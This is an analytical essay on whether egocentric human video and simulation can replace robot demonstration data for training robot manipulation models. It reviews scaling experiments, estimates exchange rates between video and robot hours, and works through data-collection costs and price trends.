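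The Generalist models are therefore good evidence against the narrow version of the data-wall view, that robots have to produce most of the data. They are weak evidence against the broader view that a shortage of physical data is limiting robotics, since the company's results improved as it collected more physical data.

### Why simulation works better for walking

Simulation would be a more complete answer to the shortage, since a computer can generate data without anybody performing a task. It already works for walking. Understanding AI reports that practically every company making humanoid robots now uses simulation to teach them to walk through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries actions and is rewarded for good results. The robotics company Figure said it could simulate years of practice in a few hours. Skild, another robotics company, trained a model for the equivalent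 of 1,000 years, and the model could then control a four-legged robot even when engineers had sawn its legs in half.

Manipulation is harder partly because rewards are harder to supply. A developer can score a walking robot at every moment on whether it is upright and moving forward. But a robot learning to hammer in a nail may never succeed by moving at random, so it may never earn a reward.

In a 2017 experiment described by Understanding AI, a simulated robot failed to learn to hammer when rewarded only for success. It learned after 50 hours of training when it was also rewarded for intermediate steps, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and learned a better technique.

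The other problem is contact. A robot hand has to deal with objects whose weight, shape and surface its designers have never measured. Walking involves contact too, but mostly between the ground and feet that the company designed, and if a foot lands slightly out of place, the next step can often correct the error.

Take a gripper that lifts a glass by pressing on it from two sides. Let $m$ be the mass of the glass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction, which describes how well the surfaces hold on to each other. Each finger has to press with a force of at least

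$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

To hold a 300-gram glass, each finger of a two-fingered gripper must press with 2.9 newtons if the coefficient of friction, $\mu$, is 0.5, but with 7.4 newtons if the glass is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2. A policy that learned to press just hard enough in a simulator where $\mu$ is 0.5 would drop the wet glass.

Developers usually vary the friction, objects and surroundings in simulation so that the policy learns to cope with many conditions. A policy that learns to grip harder will often hold a slippery glass, but it would crush a ripe tomato. To handle both, it needs to detect slipping and respond to it, so the simulator must model slipping fairly accurately.

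Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) generated 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 varied simulated environments and trained a model on this dataset, which contained no recordings of physical robots. The model then controlled a physical robot and completed several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers included only rigid objects and objects with moving joints, for which they considered simulators accurate enough. They left out fitting parts together, cloth, food and liquids.

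Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, and Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, both expect greater variety to close the remaining gap. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic. A simulation-trained model that could reliably fold unfamiliar clothes or insert a plug would be much better evidence for the substitution view than further progress in walking.

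### Learning a task from 30 minutes of video

Unlike Generalist, *HumanEgo*, by researchers at the University of Maryland, uses no robot data even in post-training. For each of four tasks, a person wearing camera glasses recorded about 30 minutes of demonstrations. The tasks were putting bread on a plate, restacking cups, watering flowers and turning a crank. The resulting policies succeeded in 92.5% of trials on average, with 40 trials per task.

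The method works by removing differences between a person and a robot:

1. Software erases the person's arm from each image and draws a virtual gripper in its place.
2. It works out the positions of the hands and objects in three dimensions.
3. It describes each object by its position relative to the hands, and the policy learns to predict the next movements from this description and the edited image.

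The relative positions matter most. On the flower-watering task, a policy that learned from the original images alone succeeded in 7.5% of trials. Adding the relative positions raised this to 85%, and the full method reached 95%. These gains came from better processing, without any more video, which is some evidence for the substitution view.

Although the method uses no robot data, it relies on existing software for finding and tracking objects that developers trained on large collections of images and video. It also needs accurate hand tracking from the glasses. With ordinary single-camera tracking, the robot succeeded much less often.

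HumanEgo's limits are close to what the data-wall view would predict. Its precision levels off at about 1 centimetre, which is enough to put bread on a plate but not for most assembly work. The method treats the gripper as either open or closed, so it doesn't learn how hard to squeeze, and it assumes that a grasped object won't slip. HumanEgo suggests that finer work will probably require reinforcement learning or further training in simulation. If simulation proved good enough for this, the lack of robot demonstrations would matter less.

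### What would favour each view

The share of non-robot data can rise while robot data remains the limiting factor, as in the grip-force model. Kadam and Parsa describe growing use of video and simulation, but also report that LingBot-VLA, a vision-language-action model, kept improving as its pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Its developers would have had reason to buy more robot data even if their stock of video had grown faster.

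So the share of training data that comes from robots should carry little weight as evidence until it is reported with an ablation and a test of transfer. The numbers below are judgement calls, but they are specific enough that a future result could fail to meet them.

| What to check | Would favour the substitution view | Would favour the data-wall view |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing video, web data and simulation supply at least 90% of examples, and replacing the remaining robot recordings with more of the same costs under 5 percentage points of success | Replacing the robot recordings costs at least 20 points, even with far more of the other data |
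| Post-training | Ten hours or less on the target robot are enough for 95% success on a new task | New tasks still take hundreds of hours to reach that level |
| Transfer | Success holds up in unfamiliar places and on contact-heavy tasks, such as fitting parts or handling cloth | Success falls sharply outside the places and tasks that the robot data covers |

GEN-1 meets the post-training condition for the substitution view on several simple tasks, if the company's figures are right. It doesn't meet the pretraining condition, because its data consists of new physical recordings. Ai2's model was trained only on simulated data, but it has shown transfer only on fairly easy kinds of contact. The π0.5 ablations suggest that data from other robots is the most important supplement to the target robot's own data.

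This sign currently favours the substitution view on whether robots are needed to collect training data, but it is much weaker evidence on whether new physical data is needed. Generalist could help settle the second question by repeating GEN-1's pretraining with half of the wearable-device recordings replaced by existing video. If the model succeeded about as often on unfamiliar, contact-heavy tasks, that would be strong evidence against the data-wall view.

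## Whether more human video keeps improving robots

In 2026 several groups tested this by training versions of a model on increasing amounts of egocentric video and measuring how well each one controlled a robot. More video nearly always helped, and two companies say they see no sign of a plateau. Whether this favours the substitution view depends on what the researchers measured, how much robot data their methods still needed, and how much video the next improvement would take.

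### From 1,000 to 20,000 hours

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and two American universities, trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of egocentric video from homes, shops, factories and other places. The researchers used software to estimate the wearer's wrist and finger positions. They converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, so the model learned from human movements in the same format it would later use to control the robot.

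To test how the amount of video affected performance, the researchers pretrained versions of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then post-trained each on robot demonstrations of five tasks. The tasks were hard, such as separating one card from a tight deck or moving liquid with a syringe, and most had 100 demonstrations. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The full method, which includes an extra training stage, raised the average success rate by 54% over a model with no pretraining.

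The researchers also measured how well each version predicted hand movements in human recordings that it hadn't seen. They fitted the error, $L$, with

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

and define $D$ as the number of hours. The fit is almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.9983$), but the formula can't be right as printed. It gives an error of about −0.006 at 20,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. The line crosses zero at about 3,000 hours. Rounding doesn't explain this, since even the most favourable numbers that round to 0.024 and 0.003 give a slightly negative error at 20,000.

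The formula would make sense if $D$ were in thousands of hours, with the error falling from 0.024 to 0.015, or if the logarithm were to base 10, with the error falling from 0.015 to 0.011. The measured points may well lie on a straight line, but the printed formula is not a reliable way to predict the effect of another 100,000 hours.

The method also needed some robot data beyond the demonstrations of each task. In an extra training stage, people and the robot performed 344 tabletop tasks in matching scenes with matching cameras, producing about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. Afterwards, the robot could learn to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones, with a success rate of 88%. It reached 55% on unscrewing water bottles. Versions without the large video collection failed at this, and so did versions without the matched stage.

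Four hours of robot data is easy to collect, so needing it is consistent with the view that human video can substitute for robot data. But it also means that 20,000 hours of video alone did not teach the model to turn what it had learned into commands for this robot from one example.

### Why a 12% fall in error can go with a much better robot

In August 2026 the company Dyna Robotics extended the range to a million hours with DYNA-2, a WAM pretrained without robot data. According to a gmagazine article that reproduces figures from the company's technical report, Dyna pretrained versions of the model on four datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. Each dataset included all the smaller ones and drew on the same sources in the same proportions, so only the amount of video differed. Dyna then post-trained each version on 14 tasks, with at most ten hours of robot data per task.

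| Hours of human video | Error on new human recordings | Error on robot recordings, before any robot training | Average task score after robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% |

The error on human recordings hardly moves. Dyna's fit for it is

$$\text{error} = 0.0691\,D^{-0.0184}$$

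so ten times as much video multiplies the error by $10^{-0.0184}$, or 0.96. That is a fall of about 4%. Over the whole thousandfold range the fall is about 12%. Yet the task score more than doubled.

Both results can be true for at least three reasons. The first is that predicting people is a different task from controlling a robot. On robot recordings, the exponent was −0.0713, which means the error falls by 15% for each tenfold increase in video. The measured error fell by 35% over the full range.

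Another is that some of the error on human recordings is unavoidable. A model can't know which of two identical cups a person will reach for. Suppose that 0.050 of the error comes from choices like this. The avoidable part then fell from 0.012 to 0.004, which is a cut of two-thirds. (The 0.050 is invented, since Dyna's fit has no term for unavoidable error.)

The third reason is that small mistakes add up over a task. If a task has 20 steps and the robot completes each with probability $p$, it completes the whole task with probability $p^{20}$. Raising $p$ from 92.3% to 96.9% raises the chance of completing the whole task from 20% to 53%.

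This sign should be measured by task success, with the amount of robot data held fixed. Another of Dyna's experiments shows that the error on human recordings can hide the benefit of extra video. The company kept its labelled data at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of video with no record of hand movements. The error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings got slightly worse.

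Average task scores can mislead too. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims in its press release that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with more human data and doesn't plateau. But the score on one task, turning the key of a lockbox, rose from 0% at 100,000 hours of video to 90% at a million. If the average weights all 14 tasks equally, that task accounts for more than six of the eight points the average gained in this last step, and the other 13 tasks gained about two points each on average. The error on robot recordings also fell by only 6% in this step, after falling by 29% in the one before. These numbers are compatible with either steady improvement or a curve that is starting to flatten.

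Nobody outside Dyna has checked the results. The newsletter topicqueue points out in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself and has released neither the model nor the code. It also found that the widely repeated claim of an increase from 20% to 80–90% refers to a single manufacturing task. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, since 27 of the 39 tasks in the robot recordings come from a public dataset.

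*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD, also reports that a physical robot's scores keep rising with more human video, though over a much shorter range, from roughly 5,300 to 53,000 hours. JD's pretraining data also includes more than 8,000 hours from real robots and 11,000 from simulation. This second company result adds some support, but it concerns video added to a large stock of robot data.

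### Adding video while robot data stays fixed

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what human video adds to a fixed amount of robot data, and which movements it helps with. They trained a VLA and a WAM on about 350 hours of real and simulated robot recordings, together with 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours of human video. Every version was trained on the same amount of robot data.

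| Change from 1% to 100% of the human video | VLA | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot | Fell 20.2% | Fell 18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated robot | Fell 14.6% | Fell 9.6% |
| Errors in wrist rotation and finger pose | No consistent fall | No consistent fall |
| Success on simulated kitchen tasks | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

A hundred times as much video taught the models more about where to move the hand, but not reliably more about how to turn it or what to do with the fingers. Success rates rose by about six percentage points. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so a gap of that size could easily be luck, but the gain is more believable because both models improved by a similar amount.

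The data-wall view would predict the finger result, but there are other possible explanations. Yuan and colleagues suspect that software makes errors when it estimates hand positions from video, and that these errors hide small finger movements more than large arm movements. If so, better tracking would help without any robot data. Their full pool of video is also only about as large as the smallest amount on the curve in *EgoScale*. Their models learned fingertip positions, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that these gave inconsistent results on a 22-jointed hand and that joint angles worked better. The obvious next step is to report finger error separately for a model trained on 20,000 hours or more.

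*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *HumanScale*, reports a much larger experiment. The researchers added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, then tested the model on 20 tasks with physical robots and no further training. Success rose from 20.0% to 30.5% without new robot data, but the robots still failed more than two-thirds of the time, only about an eighth less often than before.

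The amount of robot data may also affect how much a model can learn from human video. In its experiment with 14 hours of human video, Physical Intelligence found that skills began to transfer from people to robots only as it increased the amount of robot data in pretraining. The more tasks, places and robot bodies that data covered, the more the model gained from human video added later. In one test, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, and only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. With enough varied robot data in pretraining, adding the human video roughly doubled performance on tasks for which there was little robot data.

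Dyna and Physical Intelligence used human video for different purposes, so their results may not conflict, even though DYNA-2 needed no robot data in pretraining. Dyna used a very large amount of video to train the model on movement in general, then taught it each task with robot demonstrations. Physical Intelligence used a few hours of video to teach particular tasks to a model that could already control robots. Robot data makes video more useful for teaching particular tasks, as with the grip-force model.

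### Estimates of the exchange rate

The estimates below of the exchange rate between human video and robot data are calculated from the results of *HumanScale* and another part of Ma and colleagues' study. Unlike the experiments described so far, both compare adding video with adding robot data. In each, the researchers pretrained one set of models on human video and another on robot recordings, then gave all the models the same robot post-training.

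| Comparison | What the video replaces | Robot hours replaced by one video hour |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale*, tasks included in post-training | Recordings from a mix of robots | About 3 |
| *HumanScale*, unfamiliar tasks | Recordings from a mix of robots | No usable value, because more robot data didn't help |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, 100 hours of each | Recordings mostly from other robots | Slightly below 1 in unfamiliar scenes |
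| *Open-HumanWAM*, 1,000 video hours against 5,000 robot hours | Recordings mostly from other robots | More than 5 |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, fewer demonstrations in post-training | Demonstrations on the test robot itself | At least 0.001 |

The abstract of *HumanScale* overstates the case for human video. In a sentence about equal amounts of data, it attributes to human video a 24% lower error and success rates 52.5% higher in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. Those figures match a comparison with a model that had no pretraining on movement. Pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video gave an error about 20% lower on unfamiliar tasks and 6% lower on familiar ones than pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot data. The trials on physical robots included no model pretrained on robot data.

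On the unfamiliar tasks, the error after robot pretraining stayed near 0.025 however much robot data the researchers used. An exchange rate between human video and robot data means little there, because the improvement from more robot data is close to zero and dividing by it gives an enormous number. That number reflects how narrow the robot recordings were more than how useful human video is.

Ma and colleagues measured success instead of error, on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They post-trained every model on 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded in one tidy scene. They then tested each one in scenes with new backgrounds, and in scenes that also had clutter, different lighting and a slightly higher or lower table.

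| Pretraining data | Success with new backgrounds | Success in fully varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of human video | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 52.3% | 27.6% |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 45.6% | 22.4% |

An hour of video did so well partly because people work faster than robots. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movements, while 100 hours of robot data contained only about 8,000. At those rates, the 1,000 hours of video and the 5,000 hours of robot recordings would contain similar numbers of movements, so most of video's advantage per hour would disappear when counted per movement. A buyer who pays by the hour would still get the full benefit.

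The figure in the last row of the estimates is very low because, unlike the others, it measures how many demonstrations on the test robot the video saves. With new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of video did better after 5 demonstrations per task than a model without that pretraining did after 50. The video therefore replaced at least 45 demonstrations on each of 50 tasks, or 2,250 in all. The training settings imply that a demonstration lasts about 250 frames, so at 30 frames a second, 2,250 demonstrations come to only about five hours.

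At the prices in the earlier example, where video is worth buying above an exchange rate of 0.1, saving five hours of robot time would not justify 5,000 hours of video. But five hours is a lower bound, and it may be far too low. A robot learns little about new backgrounds from more demonstrations in the same tidy scene, so even thousands more might not have matched the video. A developer can also reuse the pretrained model for the next 50 tasks without paying for the video again.

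Neither "more than 5" nor "at least 0.001" is *the* exchange rate. Human video seems to be an excellent replacement for recordings of other robots, which the ablations of π0.5 had suggested were the most useful supplement to a robot's own data. There is much less evidence that it can cheaply replace the last few hours of data from the robot that has to do the job. Both estimates for the other robots' recordings come from one research group, which also built the largest of the video collections it uses, but the group has released its data, models and tests, so others can repeat the comparison.

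### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from videos of people. Human hands have thousands of touch sensors, and video doesn't record what they feel. A person with numbed fingertips struggles to light a match even when they can see the matchbox. Brooks also argued that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already had good ways to capture those signals, and that they have no comparable history of capturing touch.

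If he is right, a million more hours of video would still lack the information that matters most for fine work. This is another example of the transfer gap, the part of the error that remains however much cheap data is added.

One reply is that video shows the effects of touch, such as an object slipping, a cloth bunching up or a cap starting to turn, even if it doesn't record the feeling. Jason Ma, a co-founder of Dyna Robotics, says that predicting how the world will move gives robots an understanding of "contact physics". The results offer some support. The robot in *EgoScale* learned to use tongs and a syringe with camera images, an instruction and its own joint positions as inputs. DYNA-2 turned the lockbox key in 90% of attempts. It untwisted a bottle cap in 50%, after about ten minutes of robot demonstrations of that task.

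The robots also learned from robot demonstrations of each task, so these successes don't refute Brooks. Joint positions carry some information about contact. For example, a hand that stops before it fully closes has touched something. A few minutes of robot data may therefore supply a little of what the video lacks. If so, robots can learn most of what tasks like these require from video, but they still need robot data for the part that involves force. A robot that opens half of its bottles is also far from human dexterity.

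Another reply is to record touch. Ma and colleagues mention Being-H0.8, a model that learns to predict both what a scene will look like and what the hand will feel. This could answer Brooks's objection, but existing video can't supply the touch data, so someone has to collect new recordings from people wearing touch sensors. That need supports the broader version of the data-wall view.

Human video often lacks even a close view of the contact between hand and object, because most egocentric video comes from a camera on the head. Robots usually have cameras on their wrists that look closely at the gripper. When Ma and colleagues added wrist cameras during robot post-training, success with new backgrounds fell from 46.1% to about 33–34% with one design. Another design lost only 2.5 points, and training on about 1,000 hours of human video with wrist cameras recovered most of that loss. The problem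 looks solvable, though the solution again uses recordings that people made for the purpose.

Simulated tests provide little evidence about touch. According to topicqueue, a comparison called GAUGE checked three physics engines against measurements of real objects. None was accurate across all 14 types of task, and some of the largest errors were in sudden contact and soft objects. Evidence on touch therefore has to come from physical robots, but tests on them are still small, often with ten trials per task.

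### What the next tenfold increase would buy

A curve can keep rising and still be of limited use. Ma and colleagues found that success follows

$$\text{success} = a + b\,\log_{10} H$$

where $H$ is hours of human video, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in video adds the same number of points, so each extra point costs more than the one before.

With the better design, success in new backgrounds rose from 49.1% at 100 hours of video to 73.2% at 50,000, or about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. If that trend continued, reaching 90% would take roughly 4 million hours. Dyna already talks about reaching 10 million, so that amount is ambitious but not absurd. In the fully varied scenes, success rose from 21.5% to 42.9%, or about eight points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 90% would take some 40 billion hours, more than a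 hundred times Goldberg's estimate of all the video on YouTube.

The second number comes from extending the line almost a millionfold beyond the data, which is too far for a forecast. But it shows that "no plateau" is a weak claim. A developer who needs reliable robots in messy places can't get them by collecting more video alone.

Changes other than adding video can help a great deal. The finished version of the model, HumanWAM-Vanilla, used essentially the same 50,000 hours of video and the same 50 demonstrations per task, but added wrist cameras, a short training stage to adapt the model to them, and twice as many steps of post-training. It succeeded 68.9% of the time in varied scenes, compared with 42.9% without these changes. The fitted line would predict a gain that large only with more than a thousand times as much video. This is evidence for the part of the substitution view that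 relies on more data-efficient learning.

The variety of the video also matters. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of reaching 5,000 hours. In one, every dataset covered the same 2,288 tasks, so more hours meant more recordings of the same tasks. In the other, the 100-hour dataset covered only 62 tasks, and the number grew with the hours. Success rose faster in the second series, mainly because its narrow early datasets did worse, since both series ended with the same 5,000 hours. Part of the apparent benefit of more hours therefore comes from covering more tasks and places.

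About 40,700 of the 50,000 hours of video came from the internet, so nobody had to record them for robots, which somewhat supports the substitution view. But the video had to be processed first, because the model learned from software's estimates of how the hands moved. In a smaller experiment, success with new backgrounds was 13.0% without those estimates and 34.8% with estimates for about half of the video. Dyna's gains from unlabelled video don't contradict this, because Dyna added that video to tens of thousands of labelled hours.

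The same group's results also show roughly how much robot data still adds. The group pretrained a second model, HumanWAM-Goal, on both human video and robot recordings before post-training. In the tidy scene it succeeded in 92.7% of trials, against 92.1% for the model pretrained on human video alone. In varied scenes it succeeded in 84.6%, against 68.9%.

The gap of nearly 16 points falls between the 5- and 20-point thresholds set earlier for pretraining, so it doesn't clearly favour either view. HumanWAM-Goal also receives a picture of the desired result, which may account for some of the difference. Retraining it with more human video in place of the robot recordings would show how much of the gap is due to the picture.

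## What a usable demonstration costs

On the substitution view, developers should come to pay less for robot demonstrations or buy fewer of them, whereas on the data-wall view they should keep paying. Prices are useful evidence because buyers are spending their own money, but they are hard to compare because sellers quote them for several different things and almost nobody publishes the same price year after year.

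### From a raw hour to a new task

A *raw hour* is an hour of recording, whatever it contains. A *usable hour* is an hour of recording left after someone removes the parts with hidden hands, idle time or unfinished tasks. A *successful demonstration* is one complete performance of a task, which may last ten seconds or ten minutes. A larger unit matters most to a robotics company, which is all the data it needs to add one new task.

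Some footage is lost at every stage of review. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, 易 (2026) describes trying a platform run by the Chinese data company Maniformer, which pays ordinary people to film themselves working. From about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan (about $1.40) for them. The robotics company that buys the data may reject more of it later. The hours recorded, approved by the platform and accepted by the customer are therefore three different totals, and a seller can advertise whichever is largest.

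Counting demonstrations instead of hours can mislead just as badly, because a count of short recordings can make a dataset sound much larger than its length in hours does. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a newsletter analysis from July 2026, converts one into the other using AgiBot World, a large open dataset. The dataset's 1,001,552 recordings total 2,976 hours, so the average recording lasts 10.7 seconds and an hour holds about 336 of them.

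### A formula for the cost of a usable hour

Let $w$ be wages, $h$ the cost of hardware and $p$ the cost of processing, each for one hour of recording, and let $s$ be the share of the recording that is usable. If someone rejects the bad footage before processing, a usable hour costs

$$\frac{w + h}{s} + p$$

If the bad footage comes to light only after processing, the company has paid to process all of it, and the cost is

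$$\frac{w + h + p}{s}$$

In *Take Ten-Thousand*, an anonymous industry expert told Chen that collecting raw egocentric video in China costs about 100 yuan an hour, while generating usable data costs 500 to 700 yuan an hour. The founder of the data company Objectways told Yang, in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable.

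With $w + h = 100$, $p = 600$ and $s = 0.5$, a usable hour costs 800 yuan if the company rejects bad footage before processing and 1,400 if it does so after. A quick check before processing therefore saves 600 yuan per usable hour, while halving the cost of recording would save only 100. A company with these costs should care much more about software that sorts and labels video than about cheaper cameras or lower wages.

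*피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that customers of TwelveLabs, a video analysis company, mainly want it to select footage, cut it into separate actions and label them. One American customer wanted it to analyse at least 7.3 million hours of video a year.

The 800 and 1,400 yuan figures are illustrative and may be too high. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) treats the 500 to 700 yuan as the cost of preparation alone, as the calculation above does. But the expert may have meant the whole cost of a usable hour, including recording and rejected footage. If so, the calculation counts those costs twice.

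Selling prices give some reason for doubt. 易 found that an hour of data recorded without a robot sells in China for 100 to 300 yuan, well below either result. Sellers may do less processing than the expert had in mind, sell the same hours to several customers, or lose money. Buyers who order custom footage may demand exclusive rights, which prevent resale. The price of an exclusive hour has to cover the entire cost in one sale, so it isn't comparable with the price of an hour from a catalogue.

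### From robots to head cameras

Equipment costs differ enormously between methods. *AoE* (2026), which describes a way to collect egocentric video with smartphones, compares the cost of equipping one person.

| Method | Equipment for one collector |
|---|---|
| Teleoperation with industrial arms | More than $50,000 |
| Headsets and motion-capture gloves | More than $2,000 |
| Hand-held grippers with a camera | $300 to $800 |

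Spread over 1,000 hours of recording, a $50,000 rig costs $50 an hour and a $500 gripper costs 50 cents an hour. Sensei, a startup that sells demonstration data, compares robots that cost $40,000 or more with its own wearable arm, which costs under $300. It claims to collect data at a tenth of the usual cost, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. A head camera can be cheaper still. An employee of BergLabs, which checks the quality of head-camera videos, says in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* that a low-end Android phone and a headband are often enough.

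Teleoperation is also expensive because a robot loses value every day, whether or not anyone is recording with it. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates the cost of data at AgiBot's data centre in China, using a humanoid price of 308,100 yuan, a three-year life and wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour. One busy station produced about 36 minutes of data a day. At that rate, a usable hour costs 740 to 890 yuan in wages and depreciation. But the centre's total output implied an average of only 6.6 minutes per robot per day, which raises the cost to 3,990 to 4,800 yuan.

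These estimates leave out labelling, rent and management. 易 gives a selling price of just 500 to 1,000 yuan. The higher estimate assumes that AgiBot has published nearly all the data it recorded, so the estimate would fall if the company holds much more data privately.

A state-funded centre in Wuhan reports far better output. According to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026), 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours a day. Each usable hour takes 5.6 hours of labour, and each robot yields about 130 usable minutes a day. At the newsletter's wages and robot price, labour and robots would cost only about 250 to 275 yuan per usable hour.

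But the centre cost 200 million yuan to build. Spread over five years of 250 working days, that adds 1,600 yuan to every usable hour, though some of the 200 million may have paid for the robots. A buyer paying 1,000 yuan an hour doesn't cover that. If the public pays for the building, the centre can sell data for much less than it costs to make, and the low price is weak evidence of how scarce robot data is.

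Cheaper arms lower the cost of a demonstration, but recording one still requires a robot. In a leader-follower setup, the operator moves a small copy of the robot's arm, and the robot's arm repeats the movement. The operator still often can't feel what the robot touches. Potter (2026) calls the work clunky in *How to Train Your Robot* and understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

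Wages are also lower without a robot, partly because people can record while doing a job they already have. The sewing-machine operator in 易's article gets 10 yuan an hour on top of her normal pay for wearing a camera. The Business Times reports that a worker in Jakarta who records five to six hours a day can earn up to $187 a month. That is roughly $1.40 to $1.70 an hour, assuming 22 working days a month. Someone who does chores only for the camera costs more. Scroll.in describes a woman in China who films herself for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour.

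Wages per demonstration can be very low. Business Today's *Humans are now training robots by doing household chores in China* describes a Beijing studio where workers wearing hand sensors have a quota of 160 samples a day. Another worker in the article earned 120 yuan for a day shift. If the two jobs are similar, each sample costs about 0.75 yuan (11 cents) in wages.

Teleoperation data gets cheaper when robots cost less and stand idle less often, while egocentric video gets cheaper mainly when software takes over the processing. Either price could fall without one kind of data having replaced the other.

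### How much video people are recording

The amount of human video has grown very quickly. The data company Micro1 told Yang that about 4,000 people in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours a month, or about 40 hours each. If half of that were usable, as at Objectways, Micro1 would gain 80,000 usable hours a month. Understanding AI puts ABC-130K, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, at 3,500 hours, which is less than the raw video Micro1 receives in a day.

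| Company | Reported amount | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Micro1 | More than 160,000 hours a month | Raw video that contractors submit |
| Maniformer | Over 1 million hours | Data from people using wearable devices |
| NVIDIA, Human-1M | 1 million hours, of which 100,000 are public | Video with head and hand tracking |
| NVIDIA, GR00T 2 | 402,730 hours | Egocentric video used in pretraining |
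| JD.com | 10 million hours by 2028 | A target |

Maniformer has delivered more than 20,000 recording devices, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*. A million hours is only about 50 hours per device, so the existing equipment could record much more. NVIDIA is keeping nine-tenths of Human-1M to itself, according to O’Shei (2026) in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. The 100,000 hours available to outside researchers are still nearly five times the video used for EgoScale.

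The most informative entry is probably GR00T 2, a robot model that NVIDIA released in November 2026, because it shows what a developer actually used. Besides the egocentric video, 조 lists 23,500 hours of teleoperation, or about one hour for every 17 hours of video. At the middle of the Chinese price ranges, 200 yuan an hour for video and 750 for teleoperation, the video would cost about 80 million yuan and the teleoperation about 18 million, though NVIDIA may have paid quite different prices. Teleoperation would then account for about 18% of the combined cost, compared with about 6% of the hours.

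Micro1's vice president of robotics data thinks developers probably need billions of hours of data, and Maniformer's chief executive expects his dataset to reach 100 million hours. Both companies sell data, so they would profit if these predictions were right. Zheshang Securities, a Chinese broker cited by 易, forecasts that the market for robot data collection will grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174.1 billion in 2030. That forecast assumes a large rise in demand, so it isn't evidence that robots need the data.

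### Why a price needs a quantity

A fall in the price of robot demonstrations can mean that they have become easier to supply or that fewer people want them. The quantity sold usually rises in the first case and falls in the second, so price and quantity together could help show whether a shortage of physical data is limiting robotics.

| Price | Hours sold | Likely cause | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
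| Falls | Rise | Supply is easier | Collection is easing the shortage |
| Falls | Fall | Demand is weaker | Other data may be replacing robot data |
| Rises | Rise | Demand is growing faster than supply | Robot data is scarce |
| Rises | Fall | Collection is harder or more expensive | Little, until the cause is clear |

Only a fall in both the price of robot data and the quantity sold clearly favours the substitution view, and even that may mean buyers have run out of money. Falling prices with rising sales are good news for robotics but compatible with the data-wall view, since developers are still buying more robot data.

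Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, an Indian company that sells raw egocentric video, told The Business Times that the price had fallen in a year from $6–10 an hour to $2–3. He attributes this to new suppliers who recruit cheap labour. Demand was rising too. A Shenzhen supplier says in Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* that there was little interest last year and that it now struggles to meet orders. Supply must have grown faster than demand. The lower price makes human video a cheaper substitute, but it doesn't show how good a substitute it is.

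The closest thing to a price series for teleoperation comes from Robotics Center, a company that works in the market. Its *Annual Report · 2025* puts the average cost of an hour at roughly $340 in early 2024, $200 in early 2025 and $136 at the end of 2025, and its *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) gives $118 for March 2026. The company attributes the fall to cheaper leader-follower hardware, automatic labelling and shared file formats, all of which make supply easier.

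The last figure, which implies a fall of 65% in about two years, comes from the company's own benchmark and is for a standard pick-and-place task, whereas the data-wall view mainly concerns tasks with more difficult contact. There is also no matching series for the number of hours sold.

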